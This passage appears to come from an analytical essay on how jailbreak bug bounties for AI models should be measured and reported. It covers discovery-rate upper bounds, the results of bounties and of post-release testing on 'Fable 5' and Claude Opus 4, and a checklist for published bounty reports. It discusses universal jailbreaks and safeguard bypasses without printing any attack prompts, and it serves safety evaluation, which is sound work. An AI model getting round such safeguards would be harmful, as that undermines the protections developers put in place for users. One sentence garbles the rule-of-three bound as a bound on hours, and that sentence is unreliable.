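If one complete answer from the model is enough to cause harm, fixing the flaw afterward will not stop a user who already has that answer. A long cyberattack is different because the attacker may need the model's help for days, and cutting off access partway through can still prevent the damage. A bounty on dangerous knowledge should therefore focus on the chance of even one success, while a bounty on long attacks should also measure how quickly the developer notices and responds.

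### Results before and after release

Fable 5 is an obvious case for comparing bounty results with findings after release. Participants in its public bounty found no universal jailbreak in just over 1,000 hours, which puts the upper bound on the discovery rate at about one per 330 hours. SC Media reported that none of the 2,000 submissions to a private bounty contained a jailbreak of any kind. On 30 June, three weeks after the launch, Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak.

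That seems to give only limited support to the bounty result, because the public had access to the model for only about three days before it was suspended. The suspension followed a report of a narrow bypass, not a universal jailbreak. Nobody has published how many hours users spent attacking the model in that time. If they spent fewer than a few hundred comparable hours, finding no universal jailbreak would be unsurprising even at the upper bound.

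The later evidence uses different definitions. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Critical is the highest of the five levels on its draft scale, so a jailbreak could be universal and still be rated below critical. The statement also concerns a new model with different safeguards.

Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that eleven jailbreaks already known to the bounty vendor 0DIN worked on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. Hall calls eleven a minimum because the suspension cut the testing short. If 0DIN tried the same collection on all three models, the decline is good evidence that Fable 5 resists old attacks better than its predecessors. But 0DIN, which produced the count, has a commercial interest in jailbreaks. The count also covers techniques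 from before the launch and does not show that users found eleven failures of the kind the bounty sought.

Anthropic's first two tests allow a rough check of the rule of three. The invited program found no universal jailbreaks, so the rule gives an upper bound of 2.4 for the hours spent on the public demonstration. Participants in the demonstration found one, or two counting the borderline case, which is within the bound. The agreement may be partly luck, because the two tests differed in many ways.

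The two-stage filter on Claude Opus 4 is a clearer warning. Bounty researchers found no universal jailbreaks by the strictest standard, but outside experts with automated tools did find universal jailbreaks. The experts may not have searched later than the bounty researchers, so the case is better evidence about the effect of different searchers and tools than about the effect of time.

None of these cases combines the same definition, the same safeguards and a known amount of user effort, so they neither confirm nor refute the forecasts a developer could make from a bounty.

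### What a bounty report should publish

A report that a developer uses as evidence of safety should contain enough for an outsider to repeat the calculation:

- **Failure:** the exact definition, the number and general subject of the questions, and how graders decided whether an answer passed.
- **System:** the model and safeguard versions, the dates of any changes, and the share of harmless requests that the system refused.
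- **People:** how many joined, how many actually searched, how the developer chose them and what relevant experience they had.
- **Effort:** total hours and how the developer measured them, the spread of hours per person, attempts, and the tools and compute that participants used.
- **Conditions:** rewards, time limits, feedback on answers, and whether participants were exempt from account bans.
- **Results:** every accepted find, including partial ones, with its date, the hours it took and the number of people who found it independently.
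- **Exclusions:** every success that the developer left out, with the reason.
- **Uncertainty:** an upper bound on the rate, and the developer's estimate of comparable user effort after release.

It matters how the hours were divided among participants, because a total of 3,000 hours could come from 3,000 people who each tried for an hour. Exclusions also matter, because users could exploit the kind of deployment error that Anthropic left out of its first result.

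For the worked example, the main result could read: "Researchers found no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours of active search on the release version. The 95% upper bound is one find per 1,000 hours of comparable search. We expect users to do about 50,000 hours of such search in the first year, so this result is compatible with up to 50 finds." The developer could publish this without revealing any prompts or forbidden questions.

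The developer should then publish the results after release, using the same definition. It should report the number of confirmed jailbreaks and, for each one, when and how it learned of the jailbreak, how long the fix took, and roughly how many accounts had used the jailbreak by the time it was fixed. It should also explain how it looked for unreported jailbreaks, since a low count could mean that its monitoring missed some.

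Over a series of releases, these follow-ups would show whether the forecasts work. If the developer's estimates of user effort and its adjustments are sound, the number of finds should exceed the upper limit in no more than about one release in twenty. If finds exceed the limit much more often, bounty researchers are a poorer stand-in for users than the developer assumed.
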